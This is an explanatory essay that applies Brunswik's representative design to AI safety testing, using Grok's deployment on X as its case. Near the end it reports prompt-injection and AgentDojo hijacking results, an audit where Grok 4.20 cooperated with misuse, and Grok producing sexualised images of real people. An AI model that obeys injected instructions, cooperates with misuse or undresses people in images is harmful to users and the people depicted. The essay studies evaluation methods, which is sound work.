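# Representative design: testing AI models in the setting where they are deployed

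## What it means to test a model alone or in place

Representative design is the rule that the situations in an experiment should be a sample of the situations the experimenter wants the result to apply to. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed it in the mid-twentieth century for studies of perception and judgement. It also applies to the safety testing of AI models, where testers usually send a model a list of written requests and grade its responses. The same model then goes into a product that has its own instructions, tools and users, and sometimes onlookers.

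An *isolated evaluation* puts prompts to a model outside the product and the public in which people will use it. An *in-place evaluation* tests the model together with its instructions, tools, platform and users, or a close copy of them. The chatbot Grok is a useful case for comparing the two, because its developer, xAI, offers it both as a private assistant and as a public account on the social network X, where people summon it underneath strangers' posts. (The company now trades as SpaceXAI, and its documents use both names.)

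### What developers test, and how they report it

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text in response to the text, and in many current models the images, it receives. Its output is partly random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, and they found many queries for which that chance was small but above zero. A model's behaviour on even one fixed request therefore has to be described as a rate.

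People rarely use a model on its own. The developer's software puts a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that steers how the model responds, before the user's message. System prompts differ between products. xAI publishes a set of prompts for its chat assistant and the account on X, and the news story *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes instructions specifically for questions that users ask by tagging Grok in a post.

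A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks a model's input or output and blocks certain kinds of material. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters that reject requests about bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. A filter that runs in one product may be missing from another. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports such filters on "some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the places where people use the model, such as an app, a website, a programming interface or a public account.

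A *refusal test* measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on several thousand requests that break its safety policy, in six languages, each a single message with no conversation before it. A second model graded every answer as help or refusal, and the score is the share of requests that got help. xAI used its production system prompt, so a test of isolated requests can still include part of the deployed setup. Such a test leaves out the surrounding thread and the audience.

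A developer can run isolated tests before release, at little cost, and can give each new version the same prompts to see whether it has improved. But this comparison is easy to get wrong. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier runs of the same set of requests on Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had included only the English prompts, so the old and new scores were not comparable.

Developers publish these results in a *model card* or *system card*, a document released with the model that describes what it can do, which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it added. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) called the system card an industry-standard safety report. A developer may publish the card before the model is available everywhere it will be deployed. When SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card in August 2026, customers could use the model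 through the programming interface, coding tools and office add-ins, and the company planned to bring it to the web, the mobile apps and X "at a later date".

### How a public answer from Grok comes about

Accounts of when Grok came to X disagree, mostly because they date different events. xAI released the first version in November 2023, and at first only paying subscribers could use Grok on X. In December 2024, X opened it to everyone, with a limit of ten messages every two hours for people who did not pay (Roth, 2024, *X’s Grok AI chatbot is now available to all users*). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) dates Grok's integration into X to that month.

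X users could first tag Grok in replies on 7 March 2025. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, announced the feature that day in a post that KOCPC (2025) reproduced, and the reporter for heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* was trying it out by the afternoon. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, start their collection of public exchanges on the same date. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues write in *Grok in the Wild* that xAI made the feature available to all users in early August 2025. But Bobek and colleagues had gathered 169,137 exchanges by the end of May, so tagging cannot have started in August. The August date probably marks a change in who could use the feature and how much. X restricted it to paying subscribers in March 2026, and Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) gives the date as 12 March.

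Typically, someone posts a claim or a photograph, and another user replies "@grok is this true?" Indicator reports that this was the most common message to the bot in the six months after tagging began. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of requests were replies inside an existing thread. Outside the thread, a request like this has almost no content, because "this" refers to whatever was posted above it.

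Software therefore has to supply the missing part. A summary of Grok 4's system prompt by Jiangren, an outside website, lists tools for fetching a thread of posts, viewing images and videos, and searching X, though the public account may have a somewhat different set. The model works from the account's instructions, the user's request and some of the surrounding conversation, and produces text or, if the user asked for one, a picture.

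The @grok account then posts the result as a reply in the same thread, where other people can read it. The platform's ordinary rules apply to the account. According to Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), a user who has blocked Grok gets no answer, a limit on who may reply to a post can shut Grok out, and requests can go unanswered when the servers are busy. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered 62% of the posts that called on it. Grok's own description of how this works is unreliable. It told users that a follow-up question needed no second tag, but when heise tried one without a tag, no answer came.

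X also offers Grok in private, through a chat that opens from a button on each post, a separate app and a website. Only the user who requested a harmful output there sees it, unless they share it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues examine the difference between private and public use for non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), meaning AI-made sexualised pictures of a real person, made or shared without consent. This abuse used to take four steps: get hold of a tool, find and upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it where others would see it. On X, the tool is part of the platform. The photograph is often already in the thread, and if it is not, the user can attach it to the request. Generating the picture also publishes it, so a single reply now replaces the four separate steps.

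The rules on the public and private surfaces have differed too. In January 2026, after an outcry over images of undressed women and children, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from generating images for most non-paying users, while the standalone app still generated them for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A test of Grok's image safeguards that month would have given different results depending on whether the evaluator used X or the app.

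### One model, two harm rates

Evaluators run a refusal test to learn what the model will do with requests that nobody has tried on it yet, so interpreting the result always requires an inference from the situations tested to others that were not.

A little notation makes the inference easier to examine. Call a situation *x*: the request together with everything else that reaches the model, including instructions, thread and images. Let *h(x)* be the probability that the model's output in that situation is harmful, which is the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues with harm as the behaviour. Let *T(x)* be the share of the test that consists of situation *x*, and *D(x)* its share of real use. Then:

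```
harm rate in the test  =  sum over all x of  T(x) × h(x)
harm rate in real use  =  sum over all x of  D(x) × h(x)
```

*T* is the test distribution and *D* is the deployment distribution, the situations that arise in real use, each weighted by how often it occurs. *h(x)* is the same in both lines because the model is the same. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap between the two rates, which is the sum of (*D(x)* − *T(x)*) × *h(x)*. The gap is zero if the test has the same mix of situations as real use, or if the model is equally harmful in every situation, since the mix then makes no difference. Otherwise, the two rates are equal only if the differences happen to cancel out.

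Here is an invented example. Suppose an image model receives only two kinds of improper request.

| Kind of request | Chance of a harmful output | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks outright for a nude picture of a named person | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| The user replies under a stranger's photograph and asks for a change of clothes | 30% | 10% | 80% |

The rate in the test is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The rate in real use is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.2%, about six times as high, even though the model is the same.

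The test can also overstate the harm, and would do so sixfold if the two columns of shares were swapped. People make a similar error when they apply a refusal score to all traffic. Every request in a refusal test breaks the rules, but Bobek and colleagues classed only 0.4% of the requests in their sample as harassment. A model that helped with a tenth of improper requests would produce harm in far less than a tenth of its conversations.

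If the evaluator knows the share of each kind of request in real use, and the test contains enough of each kind, the evaluator can correct the mismatch by weighting the measured 1% and 30% by those shares. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request that the test left out. For example, xAI ran some tests only in English, but Mei and colleagues found that 51% of the posts calling on Grok were in English, so an English-only test leaves out the languages of about half the requests. Harmful requests may have a different mix of languages, which an evaluator would also have to find out. Reweighting also can't correct for missing requests whose meaning depends on a photograph higher up the thread, if every prompt in the test stands alone.

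Developers sometimes make a claim about *D*. SpaceXAI describes the refusal prompts for Grok 4.6 as "representative of consumer chat traffic". That may well be right for a chat app, but it would not show that the prompts are representative of what people send to Grok's account on X. Mei and colleagues found that users on X also bring Grok into disputes as a judge, an ally or an opponent, in contrast to how people use such models one to one.

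The deployment distribution also changes. In March 2026, X put tagging behind a subscription, which changed who was asking, whether or not xAI changed the model. This happened while Fontana and colleagues were collecting conversations (19 February to 27 March). Jones and colleagues point out that data from a small trial release can bring a test closer to real use but cannot account for changes over time.

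Even a test that matched deployment perfectly could be too small to find rare failures. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. If one answer in a million were dangerous, a test of 5,000 prompts would have about a one in 200 chance of finding a case. The public Grok account answered 62% of those posts, so it would have given about four dangerous answers that week. The average rate may be all an evaluator needs to know about insults, but for instructions that could kill people, the evaluator needs to know whether the model will ever give them, because one such answer is too many.

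Both averages measure only the output, so a sexualised picture that stays in a private chat counts the same as one posted publicly under the target's own photograph. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to weight each output by the damage it goes on to do, which depends on who sees it, whether anyone copies it and how long it stays up. Many public replies reach few people. Half of those that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Even 20 views of a faked nude can do a great deal of harm if the viewers know the woman in it, whereas 20 views of a wrong answer about football do almost none. When the researchers spot-checked replies that had disappeared, the post requesting the answer had usually gone too, which suggests that the person who asked decides how long an answer stays up more often than the person depicted does.

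## The argument for sampling situations, and the objections to it

The mismatch between test situations and those in real use is an old problem in psychology. Egon Brunswik worked on it from the early 1940s until his death in 1955. His fullest account is *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the first part of which had circulated since 1947. He thought psychologists had learned to sample people properly but still picked by hand the situations they put those people in. Their results therefore held for people in general, but perhaps only in the few situations they had chosen.

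### Many judges and very few faces

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people can judge a stranger's intelligence from the stranger's face. Brunswik reviewed the published studies and found that they used many judges but very few faces. One study had 274 judges and 12 children, and another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. One psychologist relied on a newspaper report about a crowd that failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. However large the crowd was, it saw only two faces, and another pair might have given the opposite result.

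The result of such a study depends partly on which judges took part and partly on which faces they saw. Brunswik calculated a separate standard error for each, using 25 judges and photographs of 46 army students. The standard error measures how much a result is likely to shift with a new sample. The judges tended to rate a person similarly on different traits, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. For two of the traits, the ratings had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The standard error of this correlation was 0.04 for new judges and 0.09 for new faces. The correlation was much larger than either error, but psychologists customarily reported only the error for judges, which would have made the finding look more than twice as precise as it was. Brunswik suspected that sampling situations might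 matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who did much to keep these ideas in circulation, was still complaining about the "double standard" half a century later. In *Representative Design* (1998), he wrote that a leading journal of social psychology was still publishing several such studies a year, and that psychologists all too often used a single person to represent everyone the subjects might have judged.

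### The lens model

Brunswik came to this problem through his research on perception. People infer an object's distance from *cues*, such as how high it stands in the field of view and how many other things lie between it and the observer. Each cue is sometimes misleading. In Brunswik's *lens model*, information spreads out from a fact, such as the object's distance, into many cues and comes together again in the observer's judgement, much as a lens gathers light.

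Brunswik measured the parts of this model with correlations. The *ecological validity* of a cue is its correlation with the fact in the person's natural surroundings. The *utilisation* of a cue is its correlation with the person's judgements, and *achievement* is the correlation between the judgements and the fact. One of his doctoral students estimated the ecological validity of several cues to distance, using pictures from a popular magazine. An object's height in the picture correlated at about 0.6 with its real distance, the number of things in between at about 0.4, and brightness at about 0.2. Brunswik treated these figures as provisional because each came from only 12 pictures. A person well adapted to surroundings like these would rely most on height and least on brightness.

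Cues also tend to occur together, so a judge can often rely on one and do nearly as well as if she had used several. For a judge who adds up two cues, the arithmetic is:

```
achievement = (w1 × v1 + w2 × v2) / √(w1² + w2² + 2 × w1 × w2 × r)
```

Here *w1* and *w2* are the weights that the judge gives the two cues, *v1* and *v2* are the cues' ecological validities, and *r* is the correlation between the cues, with each cue measured on a standard scale. Suppose the second cue has a validity of 0.8, and the first is informative only because it correlates 0.75 with the second. The first cue then has a validity of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and a judge who uses only that cue (*w2* = 0) has an achievement of 0.6. If an experimenter invents cases in which the two cues vary independently, the first cue's validity falls to zero, and so does the judge's achievement, even though she judges in exactly the same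 way as before.

Psychologists routinely use *systematic designs*, in which the experimenter varies a few chosen factors and holds the rest constant or lets them vary at random. A *factorial design* is a systematic design that combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. In one experiment on string-pulling in rats, five factors with three levels each gave 243 combinations, and the experimenters used one rat for each. This made all the correlations between the factors zero, whatever they are outside the laboratory. Experimenters want zero correlations so they can tell which factor produced the effect.

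Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, describe a study in which livestock experts judged pigs under both designs. The experts first rated the breeding quality of imaginary pigs from descriptions that combined eleven cues factorially, and they appeared to use between nine and eleven of them. Two months later, the same experts rated eight pigs from photographs and appeared to use fewer than three. Some of that drop may be a statistical artefact, because eight pigs are too few to separate the effects of eleven overlapping cues. But because the cues overlap in real pigs, an expert who has seen one good sign may also have little need for the others.

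Removing cues from a test can make it useless for predicting performance. During the Second World War, the medical examination for American recruits included a test of depth perception. Recruits had to set two or three rods at the same distance, with almost no cue except the difference between the views from their two eyes. According to Brunswik, the scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane, where they had many other cues.

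### The size-judgement study

In a study published in 1944, Brunswik sampled situations from one person's life. An assistant accompanied a psychology student through her day, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home, and stopped her at random intervals. Each time, the student estimated whatever length was most prominent to her at that moment, such as the height of a window. She also estimated how far away the object was and how large it looked from where she stood, as a painter would see it. The assistant then took the measurements.

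This gave 174 situations, and Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length was at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates of size had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true sizes when he put both on a logarithmic scale. She was worse at judging the size of the image on her retina, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.85. The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because the longest length was about 100,000 times the shortest. Brunswik pointed out that over such a range, even an error by a factor of three or four hardly lowers the correlation.

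Across the 93 situations, larger objects tended to produce larger images on the retina, with a correlation of 0.70. Someone who mistook the size of the image for the size of the object would have had an achievement of 0.70 that day. In a factorial experiment that paired every object size with every image size, the same person would have scored zero. The factorial experiment would show more clearly that the method was bad, while the sample of daily life would show how well it worked there. To check that the student was using a better method, Brunswik statistically removed the influence of image size, and her correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

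Because the situations were a sample of ordinary life, Brunswik could also use them to check other laboratory findings. According to textbooks, people overestimate vertical lengths compared with horizontal ones, and drawings such as an upside-down T reliably produce this illusion. The student's estimates showed no sign of it. If anything, she slightly overestimated horizontal lengths compared with vertical ones, but only 25 of her lengths were vertical, which was too few to be sure.

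Brunswik's study has the opposite weakness to that of the studies he had criticised, with many situations and only one subject. The assistant's independent estimates were just as accurate, but they add only one more person. The work also took what Brunswik called an "almost inordinate amount of working time".

### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Few psychologists adopted Brunswik's method, but the field did adopt his term "ecological validity" and changed its meaning. Brunswik applied it only to cues, such as height in a picture as a cue to distance. Most researchers now apply it to a whole study, and Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them. The newer meaning has reached AI research. Malaviya (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*,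 argues for tests whose results carry over to practical use, and cites Brunswik for the term, although he meant something different by it.

Hammond thought this was worse than a slip in vocabulary, because researchers were now claiming that their experiments resembled the "real world" without defining it, and felt no need to say which situations they had sampled or from where. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) makes the same complaint. It found that researchers applied the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, theories and data, but seldom said what they meant by it. One of its examples is a study in which people baked a cake together and rarely looked at each other. The researchers who ran the study remarked that they could not say how much people look at their partners in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that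 real-world interactions are not a clearly defined category. They want researchers to describe attention during cake-baking, in waiting rooms and at garage sales before working out what these situations have in common.

The dispute is older than the term "representative design". At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes to study how they learned to get out. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small box can't be expected to behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situation unnatural without saying what specifically was wrong with it.

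Schmuckler is more relaxed, and argues that the meanings of terms change as a field thinks about them, and that this isn't bad in itself. He objects more to researchers who use ecological validity as a formality in their own work or as a way to attack other people's. That seems reasonable, but the newer meaning makes it easy to confuse a lifelike test with a representative one. An evaluator could reproduce X's interface exactly and then type in fifty requests she had thought of at her desk. The test would look just like the platform but still have the wrong mix of situations.

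### Overconfidence as a test case

Brunswik had a theoretical argument for sampling situations, but no real evidence that it changed the results of experiments. Some of the best evidence came decades later, from research on whether people are too sure of what they know.

In a typical study of overconfidence, people answer questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and say how confident they are in each answer. They are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. *Overconfidence* is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. Many psychologists took overconfidence as a sign of a general flaw in human reasoning.

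As Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that people's apparent overconfidence might come from how the questions were chosen. Someone asked which of two cities is larger may not know the population of Atlanta, but may remember that it has one of the world's busiest airports and that cities with such airports tend to be larger. She picks Atlanta, and her confidence reflects how often that cue has been right. Her confidence will be accurate on average if she has a good sense of the cue's reliability and the questions are a fair sample. But people who write such questions tend to include too many in which the obvious cue points to the wrong answer. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew pairs of German cities at random, the overconfidence disappeared, and it returned when they used selected questions.

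Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggested instead that difficulty alone might account for the difference, because selected questions are usually harder, and people are generally overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson tested this in 2000 by reviewing 95 data sets with selected questions and 35 with representative ones. Average overconfidence was 9 percentage points for the selected questions and 1 point for the representative ones, each plus or minus about 2 points. The difference remained after they allowed for difficulty. This evidence is much stronger than Griffin and Tversky's, which consisted of three data points by Hoffrage and Hertwig's count.

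Hoffrage later found a limit to the result he had helped establish. He asked Austrian students about pairs of American cities. Ten students got pairs drawn from all cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten got pairs drawn from those with more than 400,000. Both sets of pairs were random samples, but only the students asked about the larger cities were overconfident.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
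|---|---|---|---|
| German cities, random pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| US cities over 200,000, random pairs | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| US cities over 400,000, random pairs | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

The students had heard of more of the larger cities, which seems to have made them more confident, but having heard of a city was a poorer guide to its size among those cities. The groups were small, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, random sampling seems to remove overconfidence only when the experimenter draws from roughly the same set of things that people learned their cues from, and nobody has a general way of identifying that set.

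The way experimenters choose questions also affects *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that they would have known it. In an experiment by Winman, 14 of 20 people showed the bias with selected questions and 3 of 20 with representative ones.

For other kinds of judgement the evidence is thinner. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed how researchers on judgement and decision-making had used Brunswik's method. Many of these researchers said they were committed to it, but Hoffrage and Hertwig, summarising the review, report that in a large proportion of the studies that used constructed cases, the cases often failed to match the environment being studied and rarely kept the natural correlations between cues. The reviewers found only two published studies that compared the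 same people's judgements under both designs. One was the study of pigs, and the other, on how business students choose cars, also found that the design made a difference. Less strict comparisons gave mixed results.

### Objections to the method

Psychologists often told Hammond that representative design could not be done, because nobody can list all the situations a person might meet and sample from the list. Hammond answered that pollsters, who have no list of everything about voters either, decide which characteristics matter, such as age and sex, and sample with those in mind. An experimenter likewise needs a theory of which features of a situation matter. His hardest example was the mazes in which psychologists ran rats, since it isn't obvious what would make a maze representative. In nature a path to food is seldom completely reliable, but in most mazes one path always led to food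 and the other never did. In 1939 Brunswik therefore built an experiment in which the reward was uncertain.

A theory of this kind narrows the problem without solving it. Hoffrage and Hertwig point out that a fair sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 10 largest, and also of the 500 largest. They admit that they have no general answer, but they suggest some partial ones. For example, researchers can use a small set that is complete, like all the countries of Africa, or count how often people come across different things in newspapers and email. An AI company is in a better position than most psychologists because its software can record the requests people make, but someone must still decide which months, users and product surfaces to include.

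Cost is a more ordinary difficulty. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, says that Brunswik's demands set a high standard, and Brunswik himself thought that meeting them in full would take projects larger than any experimental psychology had seen. Hammond expected recordings to make the work much easier. Researchers could already study weather forecasters, for example, by replaying tapes of the radar images that forecasters see at work. (Evaluators can now do something similar with real conversations and an unreleased model.)

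A random sample also contains few examples of anything rare. Brunswik had this problem with his 25 vertical lengths, and it is much more serious for an evaluator looking for an unusual combination of photograph, request and language. The usual remedy is to oversample rare kinds of situation and then reweight the results, but this helps only with kinds the evaluator has thought of. Brunswik accepted this sort of stratified sampling as a second-best method.

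Systematic design is better at identifying causes. Suppose most of a model's harmful images appear in replies under strangers' photographs. An evaluator can't easily tell from a sample of real traffic whether the model is less careful there or people make worse requests there. Brunswik proposed leaving the natural correlations alone and separating the variables afterwards by calculation, as he did with image size. This worked well in his study because the assistant had measured everything that determines the size of an image, but it works poorly when nobody recorded an important cause. He also argued that factorial experiments never isolate a cause completely, since each factor varies together with countless others that the experimenter hasn't separated from it. That is true, but an evaluator who sends the same request under strangers' photographs and elsewhere will still learn more about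 the cause than one who only observes.

The most fundamental objection is that many experiments don't need to resemble life. Douglas Mook made this case in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could cling to a wire "mother" that gave milk or to a cloth one that did not. The monkeys preferred the cloth one. If infants became attached to their mothers only because mothers feed them, the monkeys should have preferred the wire one. The experiment counted against that theory, and for this purpose it didn't matter that wild monkeys never face such a choice or that Harlow's monkeys weren't a random sample.

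Hammond considered this kind of objection the hardest to answer, and thought the two sides had reached an impasse. They may be closer than he supposed, because Brunswik had already conceded that a systematic experiment is the right choice when the aim is to show that something can happen or to rule out a trivial explanation. He objected to researchers who used such experiments to draw conclusions about how well people see or judge in ordinary life. Mook's defence doesn't apply to them, or to a developer who uses a refusal test to predict what a model will do once the public has it.

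### Compromises between the two designs

Statisticians have found a way to include the choice of stimuli in the margin of error. Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that researchers on language were treating the few words in an experiment as if they were the whole language. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the corresponding argument for social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), and showed that ignoring the variation between stimuli can produce far too many false findings. They recommend a model in which the people and the stimuli are both random samples. If every judge rates every face, then, leaving aside the noise in single ratings, the standard error of the average rating is:

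```
standard error = √( variance between judges / number of judges
                    + variance between faces / number of faces )
```

If the standard deviation is one point between judges and one point between faces, 400 judges and 10 faces give a standard error of 0.32. A researcher who ignored the variation between faces would report 0.05. Using ten times as many judges would leave the correct figure at 0.32, but using 100 faces would reduce it to 0.11. The same problem arises when an evaluator draws thousands of answers from a model but uses only a handful of prompts. A colleague who read the proofs of Brunswik's work had suggested something similar, that he might combine his two margins of error into a single test. The formula assumes that the faces are roughly a random sample. If a researcher picked them by hand, the result applies at best to the sort of faces that researcher would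 pick.

*Hybrid designs* combine features of both approaches, and Brunswik expected them to become more common. He had run one himself on what people infer from faces, using 189 schematic drawings that he and a co-author made by systematically varying the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. Another researcher later tried to check the results by matching each of ten drawings with one photograph of a real person. Brunswik objected that the photographs also differed in hair, facial lines and clothing, so one per drawing was far too few. He preferred a study that stretched or shrank photographs of real people, which kept the natural detail while letting the experimenter control one feature. An evaluator could do much the same with threads sampled from X by changing only the request or only the photograph.

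Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2024). Researchers would list the ways experiments on a question can differ and treat each possible experiment as a point in a space with those dimensions. They would then run a sample of experiments from across the space and judge theories by how well they predict the results of experiments not yet run. For a safety evaluator, this would mean mapping *h(x)*, the chance of harm in each situation, including situations that are rare today. The evaluator could then combine the map with the deployment distribution to estimate the overall chance of harm, and update the estimate whenever the mix of requests changed. However, someone still has to choose the right dimensions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with each one added.

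### What hand-picked hard prompts can show

Safety testers often choose prompts because they expect a model to fail on them. Brunswik illustrated the limits of such cases with a couple in which the wife is taller than the husband. Meeting them shows that this is possible, but not whether it is usual. He thought many experiments had the same limit and supported only a claim that begins "at least under certain conditions". For the gravest dangers, such as instructions that could kill people, it is enough to know that a failure is possible.

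A model's failure rate on hard prompts is much less informative, because it depends on how much effort the testers put into finding difficult ones. Vision scientists seem to understand this about their own material. Drawings such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, fool almost everyone. But *Visions of rationality* (Chase et al., 1998) points out that vision scientists do not conclude from this that people are generally poor at judging length. Similarly, a model that fails on 40% of a hard set may fail on a far smaller share of the requests it receives in use.

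Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a computer simulation of two rules of thumb for guessing which of two German cities is larger. On the ten largest cities, one rule was right 70.1% of the time and the other 62%. On all 83 cities in the study, their accuracy differed by about one percentage point. Similarly, one model may do much better than another on a hard test set but hardly any better when the public uses them.

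A good score on hard prompts is reassuring only if the testers know which prompts are hard. An image model that refuses outright requests for nude pictures, but complies when people ask it to change someone's clothes, will pass a test made up mostly of outright requests.

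## Deciding what is being tested: the model, the bot or the platform

A safety score applies only to the system that received the test prompts. For Grok, that could be the language model alone, the account that replies to people on X, or X as a whole. An evaluator has to choose one before sampling situations, because the choice determines whether a situation includes elements like the thread and the audience.

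The *model* is the trained network. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The *bot* is the model plus the software that gives it instructions, fetches posts, filters requests and runs other tools. The *platform* is the bot plus the site that publishes its replies and the site's users.

### The layers of a deployed system

Any one of these parts can fail while the others stay the same.

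| Layer | What it does | A failure it can cause by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn the input into a response | A new version helps with a request that the old one refused |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | After an edit, the bot brings up a political topic nobody asked about |
| Filters | Block some requests or outputs | One product blocks a request and another, with no filter, lets it through |
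| Retrieved posts | Supply the thread and search results | The model repeats a false claim from the posts it has just read |
| Image tools | Make or edit pictures | The editor undresses a woman whom the language model would refuse to describe naked |
| Publication | Posts the output in the thread | An insult that one user would have read in private appears under its target's post |
| Ranking | Decides who sees the post | A wrong answer reaches a million people instead of twenty |

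The system prompt can greatly affect a model's behavior. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included the refusal policy, because the model then reasoned about the policy before it replied. The card's near-perfect refusal score therefore measures the model together with that prompt. The model's abilities also depended on the product. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 71% in the web app and 60% through the programming interface.

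Retrieved posts can change the result even when nobody has changed the model or the bot. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that Grok's fact-checks are least accurate when misinformation first appears and improve as experts comment on it. An evaluator who tests the model on last month's rumours may therefore get more accurate answers than the people who asked about them at the time.

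In the notation introduced earlier, a new system prompt or search result changes the situation *x*, while new weights change *h*, the chance of a harmful output. A filter adds another factor. If *m(x)* is the chance that the filter misses a harmful request, then:

```
chance that a harmful output gets through  =  h(x) × m(x)
```

In xAI's tests, the filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the request included a *prompt injection*, which is text written to override a system's instructions. Suppose the model would answer 5% of such requests. Then 0.15% of plain requests would succeed, and 1% of those with an injection. If the model were deployed without the filter, 5% would succeed, over thirty times the rate for plain requests with it. The filter's advantage is probably smaller than this, because multiplying the two rates assumes that the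 filter and the model fail independently, and wording that gets past one may well get past the other.

### What Grok's model cards cover

xAI's model cards are mostly isolated evaluations. Four of them, published over a year, show how much they cover of the account on X.

| Card | Where people could use the model, according to the card | Harmful requests answered | Coverage of the X account |
|---|---|---|---|
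| Grok 4, August 2025 | Web app and programming interface | 0.00 | Mentions X as a reason to test for political bias, but gives a result only for the programming interface |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Web and mobile apps | 0.07 with reasoning, 0.05 without | None |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Web and mobile apps | 0.00 | Mentions image and video tools on X, but reports no test of them |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Programming interface, coding tools and office add-ins | 0.93% | None; the company planned to add the model to X later |

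The Grok 4 card comes closest to treating X as a place with its own risks. xAI points out that political bias in the model could affect public discourse because X uses the model. To measure bias, xAI asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a second model scored how differently Grok treated the two sides. The average score was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). This is a sensible test of the model, but people on X ask such questions in the middle of an argument, with one side's posts directly above the question, and seldom in matched pairs.

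The absence of image tests is a bigger gap. The Grok 4.1 card has none. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) three months after the outcry over images of undressed women and children on X. xAI notes in it that Grok 4.20 can generate images on X and on Grok's own site through a separate tool, Grok Imagine, but reports no test of what the tool produces. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.00% of requests in a set of multi-turn conversations about child sexual abuse, but the model produces only text, so this result doesn't cover images. SpaceXAI also doesn't say which surfaces have its extra filters, so it's unclear whether the account on X would have them. In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company had announced the same delayed arrival on X for the previous model.

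A score of 0.00 can also include some answered requests, because xAI rounds the Grok 4.20 figure to two decimal places. If the test had 3,000 requests, the model could have answered 14 of them and still scored 0.00. Grok 4.20 did much worse on other tests on the same card. In xAI's automated audit, a program expanded handwritten scenarios into longer ones that put the model under pressure, and Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios. Another test, AgentDojo, measures how often attackers can hijack a model that is using tools, for example by getting it to send an email its user never asked for. A third of the attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded, compared with at most 5% for Grok 4.1. That could matter on X, where strangers can put such attacks in the posts the bot reads, although nobody has shown that the AgentDojo rate applies there.

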